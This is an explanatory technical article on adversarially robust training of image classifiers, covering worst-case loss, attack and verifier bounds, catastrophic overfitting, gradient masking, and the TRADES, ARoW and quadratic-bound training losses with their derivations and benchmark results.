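# Designing robustness bounds and regularisers for adversarially robust training

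## The worst-case loss and the ways to approximate it

Adversarially robust training aims to keep a neural network's answers correct when an attacker makes small changes to its inputs. It is needed because of adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that the network gets wrong but a person would still read correctly, often without noticing any change. Image classifiers are the usual test case. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the ordinary way to read handwritten digits. It got 99.2% of them right, but only 6.4% after one simple attack on each image.

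Robust training lowers the error under the worst change an attacker could make to each image, whereas ordinary training lowers the average error on unmodified images. Nobody can compute that worst-case error exactly during training for networks of practical size, so designers use a bound on it or a regulariser derived from such a bound. A regulariser is a term added to the training loss to penalise some unwanted property. A network can score well on either substitute and still have a high worst-case error.

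### The objective

Robust training starts from a threat model, the set of altered inputs an attacker may use. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines this set as all valid inputs within a distance ε of the original, under a chosen measure of distance. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every pixel change by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. This limit only crudely approximates the set of changes that leave a picture's content intact. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that training on ℓ∞ changes alone gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

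A classifier outputs one score, or logit, per class, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. Training needs a smoother measure than right or wrong, and mostly uses the cross-entropy loss. For logits $z$ and correct class $y$ it is

$$\ell = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-(z_y-z_j)}\Big).$$

The second form depends only on how far the correct logit is above each of the others. The loss is near zero when all these differences are large and positive. Once a wrong class's logit is well above the correct one, the loss grows roughly linearly with the gap.

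Mądry and colleagues wrote robust training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the image, and the expectation for an average over the data. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss on a single image, and training is the outer minimisation. This form is attractive because a small value guarantees robustness against every attack in the threat model, including those not yet invented. If the worst-case loss on an image is below log 2, about 0.69, no allowed change can alter the network's answer, because a tie with one other class gives a loss of at least log 2.

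### Why the inner maximum is out of reach

The activation function makes it hard to check whether any allowed change to the input alters the network's answer. Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that without such units, the check would reduce to linear programming, a routine computation. Each ReLU is either active or inactive. Fixing the state of every unit makes the problem linear again, but *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

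In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known general method can take exponential time. Their test networks, prototypes for a collision-avoidance system in unmanned aircraft, had 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Their solver still proved several properties of these networks because, in practice, it didn't have to consider the active and inactive cases separately for many of the units.

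Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that the problem stays NP-complete even for narrow, deep networks with four neurons per layer and a single number between 0 and 1 as input. It can be solved in polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and its complexity with two or three neurons per layer is an open question for such inputs.

These results concern the hardest instances, and verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017, but the tools are still far too slow to use inside a training loop. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Each instance in their contest consists of one network, one property (say, that no change up to ε alters the answer on one image) and one time limit. A typical allowance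 would be 3.6 minutes for each of a hundred instances. Training on CIFAR-10 would need an answer for each of 50,000 images on every pass through the data, and each weight update makes the earlier answers obsolete.

### An attack from below, a verifier from above

The first substitute for the maximum is the output of an attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises it:

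$$\delta = \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

This finds the true maximum if the loss is linear over the allowed set, so that its gradient is the same everywhere there, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) explain in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Because real losses are curved, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, usually from a random starting point. It recomputes the gradient at each step and clips any pixel change larger than ε back to the limit. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, estimate that training against an *N*-step PGD attack is typically *N* times slower than ordinary training.

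Every attack returns one allowed input, so the loss at that input, the attack loss, is a lower bound on the maximum loss. The attack does not show how far below the maximum this loss is. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist where PGD does not reach.

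A verifier gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It replaces the set of logits that the network can produce with a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain it, then computes a guaranteed minimum for each lead of the correct class over another class. Cross-entropy rises when a lead shrinks, so the loss computed from these minimum leads is at least as large as the worst-case loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the common verifier that needs the least computation, carries one lower and one upper limit per neuron through the network. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) give the resulting order: attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ upper bound.

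Invented values for an image of a cat, with classes cat, dog and ship, illustrate this order. On the unchanged image, "cat" leads "dog" by 3 and "ship" by 4, which gives a loss of 0.07. FGSM cuts the leads to 1 and 3, and PGD cuts them to 0.2 and 2.5. The worst allowed change, which neither attack finds, puts "dog" 0.3 ahead of "cat" and leaves "ship" 2.2 behind "cat". The verifier can guarantee only that "cat" never trails "dog" by more than 2 or "ship" by more than 1.

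```
  0.07   0.35   0.64  0.90                                  2.41
--|------|------|-----|-------------------------------------|--
  clean  FGSM   PGD   worst case                            upper bound
```

The designer sees every number on this line except 0.90, the worst-case loss. The upper bound of 2.41 exceeds it by an amount called the slack, and a bound is tight when its slack is small. Slack depends on the weights, so training can lower an upper bound by reducing the slack without reducing the worst-case loss. Slack therefore acts as a hidden penalty during training.

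### Three accuracies

Researchers train networks by minimising a loss but report the results as accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines certified accuracy as the share for which a verifier proves that no allowed change to the image alters the network's correct answer. The paper measures it with complete verification, which repeatedly splits the problem, typically by fixing ReLUs as active or inactive, until it reaches a definite answer or runs out of time.

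The cat picture counts towards clean accuracy and towards robust accuracy under both FGSM and PGD. It can never count as certified, because an allowed change makes the network classify it as a dog. The share of images that are truly safe therefore lies between certified and robust accuracy, and robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. Mądry and colleagues tested a single CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise describes such figures as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings.

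### What goes wrong when training minimises a lower bound

An attack loss can fall because the loss has dropped across the whole allowed set or because the attack has become worse at finding the peaks. Gradient descent on the weights does not distinguish between the two.

The clearest case is what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to nearly all stronger attacks while still resisting the one-step attack it was trained on. Their network trained on plain FGSM reached 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked this failure during a training run on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%. The FGSM lower bound therefore looked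 tight when measured against PGD until the collapse, and checking it early in training would not have revealed the problem.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the failure to the loss surface, which curves so sharply inside the allowed set that the gradient at the original image no longer points towards a maximum. Wong and colleagues had proposed starting FGSM from a random point to prevent the failure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but the failure returned at 10/255.

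Training does not recover from catastrophic overfitting by itself because the training loss is nearly the same at the robust and collapsed weights, so minimising it barely moves the weights back towards the robust ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches and kept a running average of them, which stayed robust through the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level on the whole path, while accuracy under ten-step PGD lost 69–77% of its value.

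Pan's collapsed network still had 86% accuracy under a three-step attack, but ten steps of PGD destroyed that accuracy. This is gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because the gradients of its loss are a poor guide for attacks that follow them. It can easily arise by accident. Croce and Hein note that multiplying all logits by a large constant leaves every decision the same, yet pushes the network's confidence so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, leaving PGD no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference in 2018, found that seven relied on masking, and broke six of those completely and one partially. Their warning signs of masking include one-step attacks that beat many-step ones, and attacks that beat gradient-based ones without access to the network's gradients.

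Because of masking, the field needed a standard test that defenders could not mistune, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with no settings to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that does not. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but two of more than 50 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test, since passing it shows only that a network resists these four attacks. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust models.

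Many-step training attacks lower the risk of masking without removing it. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) examines TRADES, a widely used method that penalises the difference between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of the paper's runs on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class dataset similar to CIFAR-10, differed only in the random seed. One scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other scored higher under PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

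### What goes wrong when training minimises an upper bound

An upper bound never underestimates the worst-case loss, but a loose one can indicate a vulnerability that does not exist. Suppose that, under every allowed change to a second cat picture, "cat" leads "dog" by at least 1 and "ship" by at least 3, so the worst-case loss is at most 0.35. A loose verifier may still return lower bounds of −2 and −1 on those leads, which give an upper bound of 2.41 on the loss. Training will then use updates to correct harmless behaviour.

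Kaulen and colleagues report that networks from certified training, which minimises such bounds, are generally far less accurate on unchanged ("clean") images than conventionally trained ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that even the best certifiable models have a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than models trained on attacks. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues gave figures in 2023 of 57.70% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 9.54% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255. The certified network faced changes only a quarter as large, but its figure came from a reduced-resolution version of the data, so the two are not strictly comparable.

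Current certified training methods therefore mix the two substitutes, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes. Such a mixture can also help attack-based training. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) used one to prevent catastrophic overfitting when training with single-step attacks.

The best certified training methods rely on IBP, whose bounds are among the loosest available, even though a tighter upper bound would seem to avoid needless penalties. A designer therefore first has to decide how tight the bound should be. The designer also has to choose which changed inputs the loss or penalty should cover, since random noise, the output of an attack and the whole allowed set lead to different networks. The third choice is how to measure robustness. Robust accuracy can overstate safety,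 certified accuracy can understate it, and improving either may lower clean accuracy.

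## Deriving a penalty from a bound on robust error

Robust error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation. It is computed by counting errors, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it the same. Its gradient is therefore usually zero, and gradient descent can't reduce it directly. A designer can get a trainable loss by replacing each count with a smooth upper bound. Each replacement loosens the bound on robust error, and the choice of replacements determines the training penalty.

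### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The network outputs one score $f(x)$ whose sign is its answer, so the answer is right when $f(x)y>0$. Clean error counts the inputs that the network gets wrong without any change. Boundary error counts the inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an allowed change can flip the answer. No input belongs to both groups, and together they make up the robust error:

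$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{clean}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

This equation is exact, and it is useful because reducing one term can increase the other. In a toy example from the same paper, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between intervals of length ε. A classifier that follows the alternation has no clean error, but a change of at most ε always reaches the neighbouring interval, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always predicts "+1" has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. Splitting the error lets a designer weight the two terms differently.

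### From the split to the TRADES loss

To make clean error trainable, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth surrogate loss φ of the margin $f(x)y$, such as the hinge loss $\max(0,1-f(x)y)$. Let $R_\phi$ be the average surrogate loss and let a star mark the lowest value that any classifier can reach. A standard result then gives

$$R_{\text{clean}}(f)-R^*_{\text{clean}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big),$$

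where ψ depends only on the choice of φ. The slack in this surrogate step varies a good deal. With the hinge loss, an excess loss of 0.02 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.02. With the exponential loss $e^{-f(x)y}$, the same excess loss guarantees only 0.20.

Boundary error takes two further inequalities:

$$R_{\text{bdy}}(f)\ \le\ \Pr\big[\exists\,x':\ f(x)f(x')\le 0\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\ \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

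Here $x'$ ranges over the allowed changes to $x$, and λ is any positive number. The left-hand inequality drops the condition that the network is right on the unchanged input. Its two sides differ by the share of inputs that the network gets wrong and that lie near the boundary. These inputs count twice in the bound, and the penalty discourages the network from changing its answer near them even though that answer is wrong. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes this as a known problem of TRADES, which pushes clean and attacked outputs together whether or not the clean answer is correct.

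The right-hand inequality replaces the 0-or-1 count of flips with φ. With the hinge loss and λ = 1, the penalty is 0.5 when the product of the two scores is 0.5, even though the answer has not flipped. When the product is −1, the answer has flipped and the penalty is 2. Halving λ lowers the first penalty to 0 and raises the second to 3, so it moves slack in the bound from unflipped inputs to flipped ones.

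Adding the pieces gives the full bound:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{clean}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues proved that the bound is tight in the sense that its two sides nearly coincide for some data, some classifier and some λ, but it may be much looser on a particular network. For networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s, they measured a gap of about 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. The robust error of those networks was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the robust error. They also used a PGD attack in place of the true maximum when computing both sides.

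For more than two classes, the loss now in use has the following form, as given for example in *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The term ℓ is the cross-entropy on the unchanged image, and $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network computes from its logits. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight β equals 1/λ.

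This loss departs from the bound in four places. It leaves out ψ⁻¹, it moves λ from inside φ to the front of the penalty, it uses cross-entropy and KL divergence where the proof has φ, and it runs ten steps of PGD instead of finding the maximum. PGD has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence is at its minimum on the image itself and has no gradient there. (Random noise can also replace the attack altogether, an option that a later section takes up.)

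After these changes the loss is no longer an upper bound on robust error. Suppose an attack moves the probability of the correct class from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class problem. The prediction becomes wrong, yet the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the attack moves the probability from 0.99 to 0.60, the prediction stays correct and the divergence is 0.46. The penalty therefore measures how far the outputs move, which is only loosely related to whether the prediction changes.

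TRADES nevertheless worked well. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 and twenty steps of PGD, it reached 56.6% robust and 84.9% clean accuracy at β = 6, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. At β = 1, TRADES was better than that network on both measures, with 49.1% robust and 88.6% clean accuracy. PGD somewhat overestimated the robustness of TRADES, a risk that Li and colleagues later documented across training runs. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lists TRADES at 53.1% under AutoAttack.

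### Weighting the penalty by vulnerability

The condition that the TRADES derivation drops can be partly restored. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, do so in a method called Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization (ARoW). Let $F(x)$ be the network's answer and let $z$ be an allowed input that changes this answer, if there is one. Their bound, for any number of classes, is

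$$R_{\text{rob}}\ \le\ R_{\text{clean}}+\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1\{F(x)\ne F(z)\}\cdot\mathbf 1\{p_\theta(y\,|\,z)<\tfrac12\}\Big].$$

Each **1** equals one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. If the network is right on $x$ and its answer changes at $z$, then it is wrong at $z$, and the probability it gives the correct class there cannot exceed one half. The additional factor therefore keeps every boundary error and removes flips in which a wrong answer becomes a confidently correct one. With two classes, the bound then equals the robust error, but with more classes some slack remains. For instance, an attack may move the answer from one wrong class to another, and the input then counts in both terms.

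To train on the bound, Yang and colleagues replace the flip with β times the KL divergence and the condition on $p_\theta(y|z)$ with $2(1-p_\theta(y|x'))$, where $x'$ is the output of PGD. The penalty on each image becomes

$$2\beta\,\big(1-p_\theta(y\,|\,x')\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big).$$

On CIFAR-10, ARoW uses β = 3. An image whose correct class has probability 0.1 under attack gets a penalty weight of 5.4, and one whose correct class has probability 0.9 gets 0.6. TRADES at its usual setting gives both a weight of 6. Compared with that setting, ARoW mostly reduces the penalty on images that are already robust.

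Yang and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds on each of four datasets, using ε = 8/255 and ten-step PGD. They used WideResNet-34-10 for the two CIFAR datasets and the smaller ResNet-18 for the house-number and clothing datasets. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | TRADES, clean | ARoW, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | ARoW, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
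| CIFAR-10 | 85.86 | 87.65 | 54.31 | 55.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.23 | 62.38 | 29.07 | 30.42 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.62 | 92.79 | 51.06 | 51.93 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.92 | 92.26 | 88.19 | 88.54 |

ARoW is ahead in every column, but several of the margins are small. For every method, the experimenters kept the checkpoint that did best against PGD on the test images, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. ARoW was also trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. When both methods used it on CIFAR-10, ARoW's lead under AutoAttack shrank from 0.84 to 0.49 points.

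Weight averaging mattered more. The CIFAR results come from networks whose weights were averaged over the later part of training. Without averaging, ARoW scored slightly below TRADES under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 (52.95% against 53.16%) but kept its lead in clean accuracy (87.6% against 85.5%). ARoW's gain in clean accuracy on this dataset is therefore more dependable than its gain in robust accuracy.

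A breakdown by image supports Yang and colleagues' explanation. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by how well a separately trained network resisted attack on them. Under ten-step PGD, ARoW protected 357 of the most vulnerable images and TRADES protected 317, a gain of 13%. Among the most robust images, ARoW protected 3,529 and TRADES 3,524. ARoW could thus relax the penalty on the most robust images without protecting fewer of them.

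In an appendix, Yang and colleagues use the same decomposition to derive a quite different weighting, with a penalty proportional to $p_\theta(y|x)$, the confidence in the correct class on the unchanged image. They reason that only correctly classified images can contribute to boundary error. Their proof relies on a correct answer having a probability above one half, which is true for two classes but can fail for ten. An earlier method, MART, instead weights the penalty by $1-p_\theta(y|x)$. The confidence-weighted loss had 88.5% clean accuracy against 83.2% for MART, and did better under three of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The two methods also differ in their main loss term, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference. ARoW did slightly better than the confidence-weighted version.

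### Slack as a hidden penalty

ARoW starts from a tighter bound than TRADES and trained better networks, which suggests that designers should simply look for the tightest bound they can compute. That doesn't follow. Any upper bound $B$ on a loss $L$ can be written as

$$B(\theta)=L(\theta)+S(\theta),\qquad S(\theta)\ge 0,$$

where $S$ is the slack. Gradient descent on $B$ follows $\nabla L+\nabla S$, exactly as if the designer had added $S$ to the true loss as a regulariser with weight 1. If the slack is the same for all networks, its gradient is zero and it has no effect on training, however large it is.

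Suppose a designer has to choose between model A, with a true loss of 0.50, and model B, with a true loss of 0.40.

| | Model A | Model B | Model with the lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True loss | 0.50 | 0.40 | B |
| Tight bound (slack) | 0.55 (0.05) | 0.58 (0.18) | A |
| Loose bound (slack) | 1.50 (1.00) | 1.40 (1.00) | B |

Minimising the tight bound selects A, the worse model, because the bound's slack is 0.13 larger for B than for A, while B's true loss is only 0.10 lower. The loose bound exceeds both true losses by the same amount, so it ranks the models correctly.

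The general rule takes one line. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the bound and let $\theta^*$ minimise the true loss. Since $B(\hat\theta)\le B(\theta^*)$,

$$L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta^*)\ \le\ S(\theta^*)-S(\hat\theta).$$

The harm from using a bound is therefore at most the difference in slack between the best network and the chosen one. Tightness helps to the extent that it limits this difference. If the slack never exceeds 0.01 on any network, training on the bound raises the true loss by at most 0.01. Few bounds in this field are that tight on every network. For the others, the designer needs to know how the slack varies, because a bound that is very tight on some networks and loose on others can do more harm than one that is loose everywhere.

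Slack in the bound can even help. The true loss on the training images is only a stand-in for the loss on new images, and a hidden penalty that favours smoother networks may reduce the loss on new images. The quadratic bound in the next section is an attempt to use slack in this way. In TRADES, by contrast, some of the slack penalises a network for changing an answer that was already wrong, which has no obvious benefit.

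### Choosing the weight of the penalty

In Zhang and colleagues' bound, the penalty is added to the surrogate term with a weight of 1, and λ appears only inside φ. The β in front of the penalty comes from the implementation. Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that it stands in for the missing ψ⁻¹, the trade-off between clean and boundary error, and the scaling inside φ. The theory therefore gives no value for β, and they found one by experiment. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, increasing β from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and then to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and then to 81.7%. They used 1 and 6 for their main results, and 6 became the convention. In 2026, *SORA* still used β = 6 for all its TRADES runs on CIFAR-10.

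Wu and colleagues showed that a fixed β is a poor choice when the size of the network varies. They trained WideResNet-34 networks of widths 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10 with six values of β from 6 to 21, three times each. Under twenty-step PGD, the best β was 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10. At width 1, increasing β from 6 to 9 only raised robust accuracy from 47.8% to 48.0%. At width 10, increasing it from 6 to 18 raised robust accuracy from 54.2% to 56.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.9% to 82.2%.

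To explain this, Wu and colleagues measured perturbation stability, the share of images on which no attack changes the network's answer, right or wrong. At β = 6, stability fell from 69.3% at width 1 to 67.3% at width 10, while clean accuracy rose from 76.3% to 84.9%. The wider network fits the data better but is more sensitive to changes in its input, so it needs a larger penalty. They also proved that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has an upper limit that grows with the square root of the width. The proof covers networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, and an upper limit doesn't show that the gradient itself grows, but they also measured larger gradients in wider networks during training.

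The gain from a larger β depends on the attack. On the width-10 network, raising β from 6 to 18 increased accuracy by 2.1 points under PGD in a separate test, but by 1.4 under FAB and only 0.4 under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised PGD accuracy from 30.5% to 33.0%. The wider DenseNet also did best with a larger β, but gained only 0.3 points.

Tuning β separately for every network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues proposed tuning it once on a thin network and recording the ratio of the clean loss to the penalty at the end of training. Their method then adjusts β while training a wider network to keep this ratio. For width 10, it gave a β of 16.4 and reached the same robust accuracy as the manual search in 50 GPU-hours instead of 192.

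The table above may understate TRADES's performance relative to ARoW, because Yang and colleagues ran TRADES at β = 6 on a width-10 network, for which Wu and colleagues had found β = 18 to be best. However, when Yang and colleagues varied the weight on that network in a further experiment, ARoW had the better combination of clean and robust accuracy throughout.

Sometimes the theory does prescribe a weight, but the experiments don't use it. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes work first published in 2023, derives another loss with a penalty from an upper bound. The penalty is the largest distance that an allowed change to the input can move the vector of differences between the correct class's score and each other class's score. For $n$ classes and a margin parameter ρ, the derivation requires a weight of at least $\sqrt{n-1}/\rho$. With ρ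 = 1, that is 3 for CIFAR-10 and about 10 for CIFAR-100, but the experiments used a weight of 1 on both.

The networks still performed well. Zhong followed the training set-up of a strong earlier TRADES implementation and averaged three runs. With the largest network on CIFAR-10, the new loss reached 57.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 86.2% clean accuracy, compared with 57.1% and 85.3% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 31.1% and 63.1%, compared with 29.9% and 60.6%. As with TRADES, the penalty's form came from the bound, but the proof does not hold for the weight that worked.

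### What a small training loss guarantees

Even an exact worst-case loss is only a surrogate for robust error, so minimising it may not necessarily minimise robust error. A surrogate loss is called consistent if driving it towards its lowest possible value always does the same to the error. Most common convex losses, including the logistic and hinge losses, are consistent in ordinary classification, but no convex loss is consistent for all data distributions in the adversarial setting. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, credits this result to Meunier and colleagues.

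The standard counterexample has two equally common classes, both spread uniformly over the same ball of radius ε, so no classifier can tell them apart. The best robust error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer. A classifier that scores $+1/n$ everywhere except at the centre, where it scores $-1/n$, has a robust error of 100% for every $n$, because an attacker can always produce the wrong answer by moving the input to the centre or away from it. As $n$ grows, the scores approach zero and flipping their sign barely changes the loss. The worst-case loss $\phi(-1/n)$ therefore approaches $\phi(0)$, which is the best value possible on these data for a convex loss.

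Zhong proves a similar limit for restricted families of classifiers, including linear ones and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If a function of the excess worst-case convex loss bounds the excess robust error for all data, that function must be at least 1/2 everywhere, even where the excess loss is zero. Such a bound is useless, because always predicting the more common class in a two-class problem already gives an error of at most 1/2.

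The limit does not apply to some non-convex losses, such as the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at margin ρ and stays there. Because this loss has zero gradient on badly misclassified inputs, gradient descent cannot learn from them, so Zhong trains on a smoother upper bound.

None of this contradicts the TRADES theorem, which compares robust error with the best possible *clean* error. The right-hand side of its bound may remain large however long training continues. In the toy example with alternating classes, the best clean error is zero and the best robust error is 50%, so the bound cannot fall below 0.5. A bound can thus be valid for every network even if the network that minimises it is not the most robust one.

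The counterexample is also unusual. Frank shows that, for data with a probability density, a convex loss such as the logistic or hinge loss is consistent exactly when the most robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't affect its robust error. If the two classes follow bell curves of equal width with means 0 and 1, convex losses are consistent for ε below 0.5 and fail from 0.5 upwards, where the attacker can push typical members of both classes to the same point. Convex losses are also consistent whenever the two classes are more than 2ε apart. The general conditions for uniqueness are still an open problem for realistic data in many dimensions.

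*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) adds convergence rates to these results. If one class remains clearly more likely than the other at every input, even under the best possible attack, then under mild conditions on the loss the excess robust error shrinks at least in proportion to the excess loss. This result covers convex losses, even though they have no such guarantee that holds for every distribution. The theorems concern two classes and the exact worst-case loss, so they do not directly cover a ten-class network trained on examples generated by PGD.

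The negative results are no reason to abandon cross-entropy in practice. Any input that an attacker can get misclassified has a worst-case loss of at least log 2, so an average worst-case loss of 0.07 guarantees a robust error of at most about 10% on any data. But when the loss stays large, as it does on CIFAR-10, where the networks above misclassify more than 40% of images under attack, a network with a lower worst-case loss may have a higher robust error. A designer choosing between two such networks should compare their robust or certified accuracies directly.

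## Replacing the attack loss with a looser quadratic bound

If slack acts as a hidden penalty, a looser loss could train a more robust network than the loss it bounds. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) tests this on nine existing adversarial training methods, most of which save time by attacking each training image with a single gradient step. The paper keeps each method's way of generating perturbations but replaces the cross-entropy at the perturbed image with a larger, quadratic function of the logits. Robust accuracy rose for most of the methods, though clean accuracy usually fell.

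### Deriving the bound

Cross-entropy depends on the image in a complicated way but on the logits in a simple one. Let $z$ be the logits on the clean image, $z'$ the logits on the perturbed image and $\Delta=z'-z$ the change. Let $p$ be the class probabilities on the clean image, and let $y$ be a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to the clean logits is then $p-y$, and Taylor's theorem gives the exact equation

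$$\ell(z')=\ell(z)+\Delta^\top(p-y)+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, at some point between $z$ and $z'$. If $q$ denotes the class probabilities at that point, $H$ has $q_j(1-q_j)$ on its diagonal and $-q_iq_j$ elsewhere. The absolute values in row $j$ add up to $2q_j(1-q_j)$, which is at most 1/2. No eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix can exceed its largest absolute row sum, so the last term is at most a quarter of the squared length of Δ:

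$$\ell(z')\ \le\ \ell(z)+\Delta^\top(p-y)+\tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2.$$

The right-hand side is You and Lee's loss, which consists of the clean loss, a linear estimate of how much the perturbation raises the loss, and a penalty on any change in the logits. The proof uses no property of the network, so the bound holds for every architecture and every size of change. The loss also adds little training time, because $p-y$ needs no additional gradient computation. Using it with the fast method N-FGSM raised training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours, whereas training on ten-step PGD took 2.34 hours.

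### A two-class example

Suppose the clean logits are (2, 0), the perturbed logits are (0, 0) and the first class is correct. The attack loss is log 2, or 0.69. For the bound, the clean loss is 0.13, the linear term is 0.24 and the quadratic term is 1, which gives 1.37. The two losses also have different gradients:

| | Attack loss | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Gradient with respect to the perturbed logits | (−0.50, 0.50) | (−1.12, 0.12) |
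| Gradient with respect to the clean logits | (0, 0) | (0.79, 0.21) |

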